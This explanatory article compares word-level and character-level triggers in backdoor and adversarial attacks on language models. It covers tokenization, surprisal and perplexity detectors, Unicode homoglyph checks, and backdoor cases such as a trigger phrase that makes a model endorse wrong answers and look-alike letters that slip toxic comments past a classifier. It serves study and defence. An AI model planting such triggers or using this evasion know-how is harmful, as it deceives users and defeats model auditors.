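# Word-level and character-level triggers in attacks on language models: which are harder to notice, and why

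## What are word-level and character-level triggers, and what makes one stealthy?

A trigger is a change to an input text that makes a language model behave as an attacker wants. It may alter single characters or whole words. Language models now filter spam, sort reviews, answer questions and carry out tasks on the web, so even a small change can matter a good deal. Security researchers often hold that word changes are harder to notice, provided the words read naturally, and they attribute this to how the models learn. Whether they are right depends on which triggers one compares and who is looking.

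Take a harmless sentence from a hotel review:

| Change | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|
| None | The staff were friendly and the room was clean. | – |
| Typo | The staff were freindly and the room was clean. | Character |
| Homoglyph | The staff were friendly and the rοom was clean. (The first "o" in "room" is a Greek omicron.) | Character |
| Invisible character | The same sentence on screen, with a zero-width space inside "clean" | Character |
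| Nonsense word | The staff were friendly and the cf room was clean. | Word |
| Ordinary adjective | The staff were friendly and the small room was clean. | Word |
| Synonym | The staff were friendly and the room was tidy. | Word |

A homoglyph is a character that looks the same as another but has a different code. None of these edits does anything on its own. A program that sorts reviews into good and bad would most likely label every version good. An edit is a trigger only if the model under attack, called the victim model, responds to it.

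In *BadNL*, Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) distinguished the two levels by how the trigger changes the text. A character-level trigger inserts, deletes or substitutes characters within a word, including look-alike and invisible ones. A word-level trigger inserts a whole word or replaces one word with another. They took a film review that ended in the word "ideas" and turned that word into "ideal", hid an invisible character in it, or replaced it with "first" or "concepts". Each change raised a manipulated classifier's rating from middling to the most favourable.

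Whether an attack edits characters or words is a poor guide to how the result looks, though. Changing one letter of "ideas" gives "ideal", which passes any spelling checker, while "cf" counts as a word-level trigger although few readers would call it a word. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) also includes whole sentences and writing styles as triggers and ranks style as the stealthiest, but notes that research on large models still mostly uses fixed words or sentences.

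### Trained responses and misled models

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only when its trigger is present. In Khilar (2026), *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, a small model answers questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. When the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, here close to 100%. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs it gets right, here about 88%. This is the same as before the tampering, so the owner would not notice the backdoor in ordinary testing.

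An adversarial example needs no tampering with the model. It is an input altered after training so that an otherwise normal model gets it wrong. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, put the contrast neatly: one attacker fixes the model and looks for a trigger, the other fixes the trigger and changes the model. (Some researchers keep the word "trigger" for backdoors alone. The wider sense is handier when the question is how visible an edit is.)

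Findings about backdoor triggers do not automatically hold for adversarial edits, mainly because the attacker has more freedom when planting a backdoor. Someone who plants a backdoor can pick almost any pattern, because training links it to the bad behaviour. Someone who attacks an untouched model has to use whatever edits work on it, and these may be clumsy, numerous, or different for every input. If readers easily spot adversarial word swaps, that may be due more to the search that produced them than to any general property of word-level changes.

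Success rates are also hard to compare across triggers, because some triggered texts get the attacker's label even from models without a backdoor. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tested for this, a control that most earlier work had left out. Inserted fixed triggers fooled an untouched BERT, an early pretrained language model, 8 to 9% of the time, against 100% for the backdoored version. But when texts were rewritten in the style of poetry, Shakespeare, the Bible or song lyrics, untouched models already gave the attacker's label on 79 to 91% of them, and the backdoor raised this only to between 90 and 98%. Some rewrites had drifted far from the training data, and others had changed the meaning so that the "wrong" label was correct. Much of a stealthy trigger's high success rate may therefore come from something other than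 the backdoor, and Shen and colleagues propose subtracting the untouched model's rate.

Anything that concerns only the text does carry over, because a reader or a filter gets the same string of characters however the model came to respond to it.

### Tokens, surprisal and perplexity

Language models process text as tokens, which are usually common words or pieces of rarer ones. In an example from Columbia University's language processing course, *COMS 4705*, "undoubtedly" stays whole because it is in the model's vocabulary, while "beeaaaach" breaks into several pieces. A typo often splits a word in the same way.

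During training, the model learns to predict tokens from their neighbours. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", where the next word is likely to be "blue", "green" or "clear" but not "refrigerator". The language prior is the full set of these learned probabilities about which text follows or fits a given context. It reflects grammar and spelling, but also what people usually say. In a collection of restaurant queries they analyse, "chinese" follows "want" with probability 0.0065 and "english" with probability 0.0011, because diners ask for Chinese food more often than English food.

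Surprisal turns these probabilities into a scale of unexpectedness. For a token *t* at position *n* it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that token in its context:

$$S(t_n) = -\log P(t_n \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{n-1})$$

With natural logarithms, "chinese" after "want" has a surprisal of 5.0 and "english" has one of 6.8, though neither word is an error. Surprisal measures how unexpected a token is, and plenty of innocent text contains unexpected tokens.

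Perplexity sums up a whole text of *N* tokens. It is the exponential of the average surprisal per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} S(t_n)\right)$$

Low values mean the text is predictable to the model. An average surprisal of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) describes as a model choosing evenly among about seven tokens at each step.

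Suppose a ten-token sentence has an average surprisal of 2, and someone inserts a nonsense token to which the model gives a probability of one in a million. The new token's surprisal is 13.8, so the average rises to 33.8 / 11 = 3.07 and perplexity rises from 7.4 to 21.6. Inserting an adjective with a probability of one in fifty, and so a surprisal of 3.9, raises perplexity only to 8.8. (For simplicity, these figures assume that the insertion doesn't change the other tokens' surprisals.) In a 200-token text with the same average, even the nonsense token raises perplexity only from 7.4 to 7.8. Measuring the perplexity of the whole text can therefore miss an inserted token that would stand out if each token were checked separately.

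The formula uses only the words before the one being scored. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) contrasts it with a version that also uses the words after it. In "the small was clean", for example, "small" doesn't seem odd until the next word, "was".

A detector usually judges how ordinary a text is using probabilities from its own language model, called the scoring model, rather than from the victim model. For example, in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) put backdoors into BERT and scored the texts with GPT-2.

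### Who is looking

Whether a trigger is stealthy depends on who might notice it. Yang and colleagues distinguished the company that runs a system from the people who use it, but a finer division helps.

A human reader can use only the text on the screen and knowledge of the language. A reader who notices an oddity may not suspect an attack, since people often make typos. A better measure of stealth is suspiciousness, which is how strongly a reader believes that a computer has altered the text. A zero-width space is invisible, so it gives the reader no reason for suspicion.

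The order is nearly reversed for an automatic check on one input. Software compares character codes, so it can tell a Greek omicron from a Latin "o" as easily as it can tell a "q" from an "o". The check may also compute surprisal. Yang and colleagues delete each word in turn, mark the words whose removal leaves the lowest perplexity as suspicious, and count how often the trigger is among them.

Someone auditing training data can compare thousands of texts and find a pattern that isn't visible in any single one. One method that Shen and colleagues describe searches the entire set for recurring words that strongly affect the outcome. Even an unremarkable adjective may stand out if it keeps appearing with the same label. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology from the US standards institute NIST, add that this kind of data cleaning works better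 when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data.

A model auditor may have no text that contains the trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) describes a practitioner who has downloaded a model, or paid an outside firm to train one, and wants to check it before adopting it. The auditor can run the model on candidate triggers or, as Khilar does, examine its weights (the numbers set during training) without running it. How naturally the trigger reads doesn't directly affect this work. Auditing the training data or the model doesn't help against adversarial examples, which leave no trace in the data or the weights.

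The last observer is a user who sets off the backdoor by accident. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the full trigger that still set off the backdoor, and a high rate exposes the attack to people who were not looking for it. Yang and colleagues tested a BERT model whose trigger was a bland 14-word sentence about watching a film with friends at a nearby cinema. The full sentence set off the backdoor 96% of the time, and its first eight words alone did so 94% of the time. An honest reviewer might write those eight words, but the experimenters inserted the fragments themselves, so the 94% does not measure how often real reviews would set off the backdoor.

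*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested three newer backdoored models on 5,000 general-purpose requests. One-word triggers went off by mistake on 0.8 to 1.2% of the requests, and two-word combinations on 0.2 to 0.3%. At a rate of 1%, a service with a million requests a day would misfire about ten thousand times a day.

### Why early triggers were nonsense words

Kurita and colleagues, whose 2020 work set the pattern for many later experiments, used the strings "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb" as triggers because they rarely appear in ordinary text and so are unlikely to activate a backdoor by accident. They found that a backdoor in a downloaded model survived when its new owner trained it further on a task of their own. On film reviews, the strings made the model classify negative reviews as positive up to 100% of the time, with almost no loss of accuracy on text without the strings.

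They avoided common words for two reasons. A word like "the" would set off the backdoor on unrelated texts and reveal it. The owner's further training would also overwrite what the model had learned about such a word. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) supports the first reason, since it found "the" in 93 to 99.5% of conversation rounds in three collections of chat data.

Rare strings are easier to detect because they have high surprisal in any context. Chen and colleagues objected that both people and machines can easily pick out "cf" and "bb". Kurita and colleagues had sketched an audit that tries every word in the vocabulary and looks for rare ones with an outsized effect, and it exposed the triggers on two of their three tasks. But they also reached a 100% success rate using the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, so the method doesn't require nonsense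 strings. A proper name is uncommon enough to limit accidental activation and still fits in ordinary prose.

### Which words the claim is about

Word-level triggers vary widely. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, uses the strings "tq", "cf" and "mn" in some experiments and the ordinary words "completely" and "entirely" in others. A third kind falls between these two: an ordinary word that sounds odd where it is placed. Omar (2023), in *Backdoor Learning for NLP*, reproduces a review that calls a film "devoid of screenplay merit" after the trigger "screenplay" is inserted.

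The literature can seem to contradict itself because some inserted words fit their sentences better than others. Shen and colleagues class inserted fixed words as unstealthy because they break the flow of a sentence and a perplexity check removes them easily. That is a fair description of a rare token like "cf", but it may not apply to an ordinary word that fits its context, such as "small" in "the small room".

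The claim worth testing is that a word that fits its sentence in grammar and meaning is harder to notice than a changed character, both for a reader and for an automatic check on a single text, because such a word is already fairly probable in its context. This is narrower than the claim that word-level triggers are always stealthier than character-level ones. Invisible characters and homoglyphs complicate even the narrower claim, since they can be harder for a reader to notice than any fluent word, yet a few lines of code can detect them.

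## What does a language model register when a character or a word changes?

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens from a fixed list and gives the language model only their numbers, so the model never receives the letters themselves. An edit affects the model only through the tokens it changes, and one wrong letter often changes more tokens than one extra word does.

### From the edit to the tokens

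Most tokenizers get their list of tokens from a large collection of text. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes and keeps merging the pair that most often occurs side by side until the list is full. Most typos are too rare to get onto this list. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TokSuite* that a tokenizer built on web text with many instances of "teh" is more likely to give that typo its own token.

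When a familiar word has one wrong letter, it no longer matches its entry in the tokenizer's list, so the tokenizer splits it into shorter entries that do match, which may be unrelated to the word. In one *TokSuite* example, a spacing error in the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count") makes the Llama 3.2 tokenizer produce "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı".

Tokenizers work on character codes, so a look-alike or invisible character breaks up a word as thoroughly as a visible typo does, unless the tokenizer replaces or removes it first. One example is a Greek omicron in place of an "o" in "room".

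Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, counted the changed tokens for five families of tokenizers. At equal rates of corruption, replacing characters changed 4 to 10 times as many tokens as deleting words, partly because changing 10% of a text's characters takes far more edits than deleting 10% of its words. The gap per edit was smaller. At the 10% rate, replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, and deleting one word changed 1.0 to 1.7.

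Inserting words is closer to what a word-level trigger does. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared keyboard slips such as "expkains" with added filler words such as "um" and "you know", using the tokenizers of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen models. They measured fragmentation as the number of new tokens relative to the length of the clean prompt. Keyboard slips caused roughly two to three times as much fragmentation as fillers. With one word in ten affected, fragmentation averaged 0.039 for keyboard slips and 0.015 for fillers, and with three in ten, it averaged 0.147 and 0.048.

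### From the tokens to surprisal

The model gives each piece a probability, and the probability of the whole word is the product of these. Surprisal is a logarithm, so the word's surprisal is the sum of the surprisals of its pieces, as *Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles* (2024) notes.

In an invented example, a word that fits its sentence has a surprisal of 4 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), or a probability of about 1 in 55. A typo splits the word into three pieces with surprisals of 9, 6 and 5 nats, which add up to 20 nats, or about 1 in 485 million. An ordinary adjective inserted into the same sentence has a surprisal of about 3.5 nats (1 in 33), and a nonsense word has about 12 (1 in 163,000).

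The table applies these numbers to a ten-token sentence with an average surprisal of 2, again assuming that the other tokens keep their surprisals.

| Edit | Surprisal of the word in question | Total for the sentence | Tokens | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 20 | 10 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| Typo | 9 + 6 + 5 = 20 | 36 | 12 | 3.0 | 20.1 |
| Inserted nonsense word | 12 | 32 | 11 | 2.9 | 18.3 |
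| Inserted adjective | 3.5 | 23.5 | 11 | 2.1 | 8.5 |

The typo adds the most surprisal in total, but this is spread over three tokens, so the average is barely higher than for the nonsense word. No single token of the typo is as unexpected as the nonsense word. Which stands out more depends on whether a detector scores words, averages or single tokens. The adjective adds little surprisal by any of these measures.

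(Adding up the pieces isn't always exact. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) derives a word's probability separately for tokenizers that mark where a word ends. Others, including GPT-2's, mark where the next word begins, and the sum then needs a correction for the chance that the word isn't finished.)

In real text, an odd token also affects the predictions that follow it. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, measured the combined effect by making six kinds of change to 300 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They tested four GPT-2 models and two Qwen2.5 models. The table gives the results for the smallest GPT-2 at a rate of 5%. Output divergence is the edit distance, scaled from 0 to 1, between the model's continuations of the clean and altered passages.

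| Change | Average surprisal per token | Corresponding perplexity | Output divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | 50 | 0 |
| Random characters | 6.10 | 444 | 0.54 |
| Keyboard typos | 5.91 | 368 | 0.51 |
| Random tokens | 4.81 | 122 | 0.18 |
| Random words | 4.67 | 107 | 0.21 |
| Shuffled tokens | 4.37 | 79 | 0.11 |
| Synonyms | 4.21 | 68 | 0.13 |

The study found much more surprise after character changes than after random word replacements, but it doesn't show that one typo is more surprising than one random word. The rate for characters is per character, and the rate for words is per word. If words have five letters on average, changing 5% of the letters damages about 23% of the words. The first two changes therefore affected four or five times as many words as the random replacements did, which could account for most of the gap.

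The comparison between random words and synonyms is fairer because both rates are per word. Synonyms raised the average surprisal by 0.30 nats and random words by 0.76. At a rate of 30%, the increases were 1.51 and 3.46. Both are word-level changes, but synonyms are closer in meaning to the original words and raised surprisal less than half as much. They did so even though a dictionary synonym often fits its new sentence only loosely. This fairly directly supports the idea that fitting the sentence keeps a word's surprisal low.

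Average surprisal can fall as the damage gets heavier. With random characters, it was 7.21 at a rate of 30% but 6.73 at 50%. At the higher rate, the text has probably broken into so many short pieces that each one is easier to guess, while the total surprisal keeps growing.

At the 5% rate, the increase in surprisal differed between GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 by less than 0.1 nats for characters, typos, words and synonyms. The differences were larger at higher rates, but the two model families split text into different tokens, so their per-token averages are only roughly comparable.

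Chan and colleagues also compared the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes for each token at each layer. In GPT-2, typos and random characters made the hidden states less similar to those of the clean text than any other change did. But the comparison matches tokens by position. Once a typo has added two tokens, the fortieth token of one text and the fortieth of the other belong to different words, so part of the dissimilarity comes from this shift.

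A second measure, intrinsic dimension, estimates how many independent directions the hidden states vary in. At higher rates, character changes lowered it in the early layers while random tokens raised it, so the two kinds of damage evidently differ in nature as well as in size.

The third measurement concerned attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Heads that continue repeated sequences tended to spread their attention more widely in altered text. The experimenters also replaced the output of single heads with their output on the unaltered text, and doing this to heads that copy tokens tended to undo the most damage. They could run this test only on random tokens and shuffling, which leave the number of tokens unchanged, so it isn't known whether the same heads matter for typos.

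### How much depends on the tokenizer

Ordinary models differ in their data, size and training as well as their tokenizers, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of tokenizers alone. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained 14 models of about a billion parameters each, with the same architecture, data sources and starting values but different existing tokenizers. They asked the models simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, in clean and altered versions. The questions were in five languages, and native speakers made the alterations.

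For spelling and similar errors in English, the relative loss of accuracy ranged from 4% with ByT5, which works on single bytes, to 18% with Tekken, a tokenizer from the company Mistral. For noise such as typos and scanning errors, the average loss was 15% in English and 21% in the other languages. TokenMonster, which has only 32,000 tokens and looks ahead before choosing where to split the text, had the smallest loss in English, at 10%. ByT5 lost 14%, about the same as the GPT-2 tokenizer, so working on bytes doesn't protect against every kind of error. It also splits texts into many more tokens.

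Unicode styling, which replaces letters with decorative forms such as circled ones, caused the largest losses, averaging 53%. XGLM lost only 11% because its tokenizer first converts such letters to plain ones. Model size had a small effect. With the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, the average loss over all alterations was 26% at both 300 million and one billion parameters, and 22% at seven billion.

These are losses of accuracy, and a model could assign a typo a low probability and still answer correctly. But they show that the same typo can affect two models differently. Tao and colleagues found this pattern in nine models that turn sentences into vectors. As they deleted more words, the models' performance declined at nearly the same rate, with a spread of 2.2% between them. The spread was 3.3% with synonyms and 14.2% with random characters. Among models that shared a tokenizer, the random-character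 spread fell to between 5.6% and 8.6%. The gap between word and character changes was smaller in 18 generative models, with spreads of 2.0% for deleted words and 4.8% for random characters.

To test whether tokenization was the cause, they gave the same training to a model that reads single characters and to three that read pieces of words. With 10% of characters replaced, the character-level model kept 70% of its performance and the others kept 49 to 55%. With words deleted, all four did about equally well. A detector's score for a misspelled word therefore depends partly on the scoring model's tokenizer. A score for an ordinary word should carry over better from one model to another, although nobody in these studies measured that directly.

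### What fragments do to the answers

Zhu and colleagues tested whether fragmentation harms reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B correctly answered 84.5% of the school maths problems in GSM8K. With one word in ten altered, its accuracy fell to 70.6% for keyboard slips and 56.9% for swapped letters ("meltde"), but only to 84.0% for fillers. Of the edits tested, fillers most resemble a fluent inserted trigger, because they are ordinary words in natural places that add nothing to the question.

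More capable models are not immune. Over four benchmarks, keyboard slips cost GPT-5.4 an average of 9 percentage points, and 15 points when its extended reasoning was switched on. (These tests used only 100 questions per benchmark.)

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the extra tokens do harm simply by making the prompt longer. They padded prompts with neutral words until they were as long as the misspelled ones. Llama 3.1-8B scored 68.2% with letter swaps, 66.2% with padding and 64.2% with keyboard slips. The gap between padding and keyboard slips is small for 500 problems. Stronger evidence that length isn't the whole explanation comes from 4,160 cases in which the model had answered the clean question correctly. Fragmentation was the best single predictor of which answers would become wrong, and it predicted them even better after the researchers allowed for length.

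Fragmentation alone doesn't explain the harm, though. Typical scanning errors, such as "rn" for "m", fragmented the maths problems more than letter swaps did, but Llama 3.3-70B got 91% of them right, compared with 95% for clean text and 79% with swaps. Zhu and colleagues think that scanning errors produce pieces that were already in the model's training data. If so, a character-level edit does less harm when its fragments appeared in that data.

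The fragments also drew a disproportionate share of the model's attention. When the experimenters reduced the attention to unusual tokens, accuracy fell further, by up to 31 points. The model seems to need the fragments to work out what the word was, rather than being distracted by them.

### Recovering the word

Some models can still solve problems when the text is disrupted far more than it would be by a few typos. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tests models on text with an invisible character after every visible one, a method originally meant to stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot. The word "the" becomes six tokens, half of them noise, and no familiar word remains intact. DeepSeek-Reasoner solved 88.5% of the altered GSM8K problems, compared with 94.4% of the clean ones. Qwen3-30B fell from 95.6% to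 57.5%, and Llama 3.1-70B from 93.6% to 10%.

Most of this loss comes from the noise rather than the splitting. When Zhuo and colleagues split clean problems into single letters, Qwen3-32B still solved 93.0%, down from 95.6% normally, and Llama 3.1-70B solved 88.3%. Only the smaller models did badly. Zhuo and colleagues also found that when Qwen3-30B wrote out the cleaned-up question before answering, it wrote whole words rather than separate letters. They take this as a sign that the model had already worked out the words internally.

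*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. They gave models questions cut into single letters and checked whether the hidden states matched the original words. In Gemma-2-9B, about 96% of the words appeared in the hidden states. Erasing these words from the early layers sharply reduced accuracy, so the model was using them. Erasing them from late layers made little difference. Preventing the letters of a word from exchanging information in the early layers also reduced accuracy. Gemma lost only 4 to 8 points on the letter-by-letter questions and Qwen2.5-7B lost 2 to 9, whereas Llama-3.2-3B lost 31 to 36.

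Tokenizers always cut a given string in the same way, so a model has little occasion to learn that "prob" followed by "able" is the same as "probable". In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) tested OLMo-2-7B at various stages of its training on prompts with unusual cuts but no misspellings. The unusual cuts shifted the hidden states, and in all but the last layer this shift shrank as training went on, though never to zero. The shifts caused by typos followed the same pattern.

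A model also doesn't need to train on damaged text to recover from it. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small models only on clean number sequences, yet the models could often continue a sequence correctly after some of its numbers had been blanked out or replaced. They traced where the repair took place by copying parts of the clean computation into the damaged one. In the first layer, the damaged positions mattered about 20 times as much as the intact ones. By the fourth or fifth of the ten layers, the intact positions mattered more, and near the end almost everything depended on the position where the model makes its prediction. Larger pretrained models showed the same progression.

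*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested 18 Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models with realistic typos. The typos consistently lowered performance, especially when the models had to reason or write text, and even large models did noticeably worse. Larger models in a family handle letter-by-letter text better than smaller ones, but this evidently doesn't fully protect them against ordinary typing errors.

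### How a typo can be surprising and still easy to repair

The same language prior makes a typo improbable and helps the model interpret it. Surprisal depends on the probability the model assigned to the token before reading it. The model repairs the typo afterwards, when it can use both the damaged word and its context.

Suppose the model sees a string *s* in context *c* and the writer meant the word *w*. If the chance of a misspelling depends only on the word, Bayes' rule gives the probability of that reading:

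$$P(w \mid s, c) = \frac{P(s \mid w)\,P(w \mid c)}{P(s \mid c)}$$

The string's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the denominator, $P(s \mid c)$. Repair depends on the whole fraction, which can be close to 1 even when the denominator is tiny.

Another example with invented numbers is "The staff were freindly". The prior gives "friendly" a probability of 2% at this point, and writers misspell it this way once in 10,000 times. The string "freindly" then has a probability of about two in a million and a surprisal of 13.1 nats. If all other explanations, such as an unfamiliar brand name, have a combined probability of one in 100 million, "friendly" is the right reading with a probability of 99.5%. Real models needn't carry out this calculation, but it shows how a typo can be as unexpected as a nonsense word while leaving hardly any doubt about its meaning.

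Context can strongly indicate which word is meant when the spelling allows several. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, collected words that differ only in the order of their inner letters, such as "form" and "from". They hid these words in more than 2.5 million sentences and had BERT choose between the candidates using only the rest of the sentence. BERT picked the right word 96.6% of the time. The surrounding text was not scrambled, so the test shows how much context can help but doesn't measure how well BERT reads scrambled text.

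A misspelled word can also have high surprisal without being very hard for people to read. In *Character-based Surprisal as a Model of Reading Difficulty in the Presence of Error*, Hahn, Keller and colleagues (2019) found that errors slow readers down but that people mostly cope with them easily. Word-level surprisal predicted this badly because it treats a misspelled word as an unknown one, while character-level surprisal matched the reading times. A detector that scores tokens may therefore rate a typo as far more surprising than a reader would.

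A low surprisal doesn't guarantee that the meaning has survived. In the maths problems of Zhu and colleagues, 77% of the previously correct answers turned wrong when a letter swap hit a number, compared with 33% when it didn't. Swapping the digits of 14 gives 41, an ordinary number that adds little surprisal and gives the model nothing from which to recover the original. Word edits can also change the meaning without adding much surprisal. When Tao and colleagues compared edits that changed the same number of tokens, word edits shifted the model's representation of the text about three times as far as character edits. Garg and Beck found that scrambled spelling did less harm to answers than deleting words or replacing them with function words. Calling the hotel room "small" adds only a few nats of surprisal but changes the review's description of the room, whereas misspelling "friendly" as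 "freindly" leaves the review's meaning unchanged.

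## Which simple checks catch character changes, and is there an equivalent for words?

A program can often find a changed character by looking up the string in a list, without understanding the sentence. "Freindly" is in no dictionary, "rοom" with a Greek omicron mixes two alphabets, and a zero-width space has a code that English prose almost never contains. An inserted "small" passes all these checks because it is a correctly spelled English word. Attempts to find word changes with similarly simple checks have relied instead on how common the words are and on how the victim model represents the text.

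### Spelling checkers

A spelling checker looks up each word in a dictionary and flags those it doesn't find. A corrector also replaces the unknown word with a similar known one, usually the one that needs the fewest letter changes. For example, it changes "freindly" back to "friendly". If the misspelling was a trigger, this correction stops it from reaching the victim model. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lists spelling checks as one of the two main defences for text at the time, along with adversarial training, which means training the model on altered examples.

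Spelling checks also catch nonsense words such as "tq" and "mb", but not misspellings that form another valid word. A larger dictionary misses more of these because more misspellings match a rare word, but a smaller one flags names, slang and technical terms.

Real typos are a bigger problem. A misspelled word in an online review almost always comes from a hasty writer, so flagging every unknown word would produce so many false alarms that the few real attacks would be easy to miss. Correcting words without flagging them avoids the alarms, but it also removes the evidence of an attack and sometimes changes what an innocent writer meant.

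### Why normalisation leaves the omicron alone

Unicode is the standard that gives each character in the world's writing systems a code. Some characters can be encoded in more than one way. For example, "ä" can be a single code or the code for "a" followed by a code for the umlaut. Normalisation converts these alternatives to one form so that programs can compare texts reliably.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent characters are the same character and should always look the same, like the two encodings of "ä", or the ohm sign and the Greek capital omega. Compatibility equivalence also covers variants that look different, such as circled digits, ligatures and superscripts. NFKC normalisation merges both kinds, so it converts circled letters, which caused large losses in the tokenizer tests of Altıntaş and colleagues,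 back to plain ones.

Greek omicron and Latin "o" look alike, but Unicode treats them as different letters, and they are not equivalent in either sense. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Considerations* explains that older character sets often kept such pairs apart, and that converting old data to Unicode must not lose the distinction. Look-alikes can also behave differently. The Consortium's *Security Issues FAQ* points out that Latin "B" and Greek Beta look the same in most fonts, but their lowercase forms are "b" and "β". If the capitals shared a code, a program couldn't determine which lowercase letter to use.

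Software for international domain names applies NFKC to every name, so domain names are a direct test of it. In the examples from *Unicode Security Considerations*, the name "ät" ends up the same whichever coding of "ä" the user typed. But "tοp" with an omicron remains a different name from the ordinary "top" after normalisation. It becomes "xn--tp-jbc" in the internal format, while the ordinary "top" stays "top".

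NFKC also leaves zero-width spaces in place. It can damage harmless text by removing superscript formatting, which turns 2⁵ into 25. For this reason, the Unicode Consortium warns against applying it blindly to arbitrary text.

### Tables of look-alikes

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) describes a tool designed for characters that merely look alike. A table assigns each confusable character a prototype, which is the character or sequence it resembles. A program uses the table to compute a "skeleton" for a string:

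1. Break up combined characters, so that "ä" becomes "a" plus an umlaut.
2. Remove invisible characters such as the zero-width space.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype.
4. Repeat the first step on the result.

(Text that runs from right to left needs some reordering first.) Two strings are confusable if they have the same skeleton. According to paultendo's blog post *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the table covers about 6,565 characters and maps Greek omicron to "o", so both spellings of "room" have the same skeleton. The word "clean" also has the same skeleton with or without a zero-width space inside.

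The method compares two strings, so a detector checking a hotel review has to supply the second one. It could, for instance, look for strings that aren't in the dictionary but have the same skeleton as a word that is. This rule would flag "rοom", and also "c1ean" with a digit one, because the table maps that digit to the letter "l".

A program can also check whether a word mixes scripts, such as Latin and Greek. It lists the scripts in which each character occurs and looks for one that all the characters share. The letters of "rοom" have no script in common, so the check catches it. But it passes "ѕсоре", which is written entirely in Cyrillic letters and looks just like the English word "scope". It also ignores symbols that belong to no particular script, so "℮", the estimated sign on food packaging, can stand in for an "e". Testing whole sentences would catch the Cyrillic "ѕсоре" in an English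 sentence, but it would also flag every English sentence that quotes a Russian word in Cyrillic.

The table has gaps. A comparison of letter shapes in paultendo's *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt* found that nearly half of the missing characters resemble "l", "i" or "j", which are little more than vertical strokes. The closest match was the "I longa", a letter from Latin inscriptions that is almost identical to "l" in one common font. It belongs to the Latin script, so the script check misses it too, but a dictionary lookup would still flag a word containing it.

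In other places the table is too broad. The documentation of a Ruby library on RubyDoc.info lists the characters that count as an "o", which include omicron but also the Greek sigma, the zeros of several Indian scripts and an Arabic digit five. Using the table to clean up a Greek text would turn every sigma into an "o".

### What the character checks cost

The Unicode Consortium wrote its security rules mainly for identifiers, such as domain and user names, where a registry can forbid unusual characters. Ordinary prose can't be restricted as tightly, because legitimate text sometimes mixes scripts. *Unicode Security Considerations* lists "Toys-Я-Us" and "Ωmega" as legitimate mixed-script names, and Russian writers combine Latin abbreviations with Russian words, as in "XML-документы". Searching for words that have a lookalike in another alphabet works no better. Even "circle" has one in Cyrillic,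 and the Consortium expects this search to flag a large number of legitimate strings.

Invisible characters also have legitimate uses. One Persian string means "names of", but with an invisible non-joiner in the middle it means "a letter". The Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" needs an invisible joiner to display correctly. A filter that strips all invisible characters would damage text in both languages.

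A service that handles only English can avoid most of this trouble by accepting the usual letters, digits and punctuation and checking everything else. Names and quotations will still cause some false alarms. A service that accepts many languages has to find out which characters are normal in each.

### A backdoor that people can't see and a program can

In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) put a backdoor into a BERT model that detects toxic comments. When a few letters of a toxic comment were replaced with look-alikes from the Unicode Consortium's table, the model rated the comment as harmless, though it looked the same to a human reader. BERT's tokenizer had no entry for the altered words, so it replaced each of them with the same token for unknown text. The model easily learned to respond to this token because it was very unusual and was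 the same whatever the original word was.

With one look-alike letter at the start of the comment, the attack success rate was 83.7%, and with three it was 98.7%. The model's performance on normal comments hardly changed. Altering 87 comments, or 0.3% of the training set, was enough to reach a 97.9% success rate. Someone who read a random thousand of the roughly 29,000 training comments would see about three of the altered ones and notice nothing. A program that lists unusual character codes could search the whole set and find all 87, probably along with some unaltered comments.

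Li and colleagues concede that a checker for word errors could easily filter out the look-alike characters, but they object that the check takes time and might delete characters that belong in the text, such as those in mathematical formulas. For systems that do run such a filter, they built another backdoor whose triggers are fluent sentences written by a language model.

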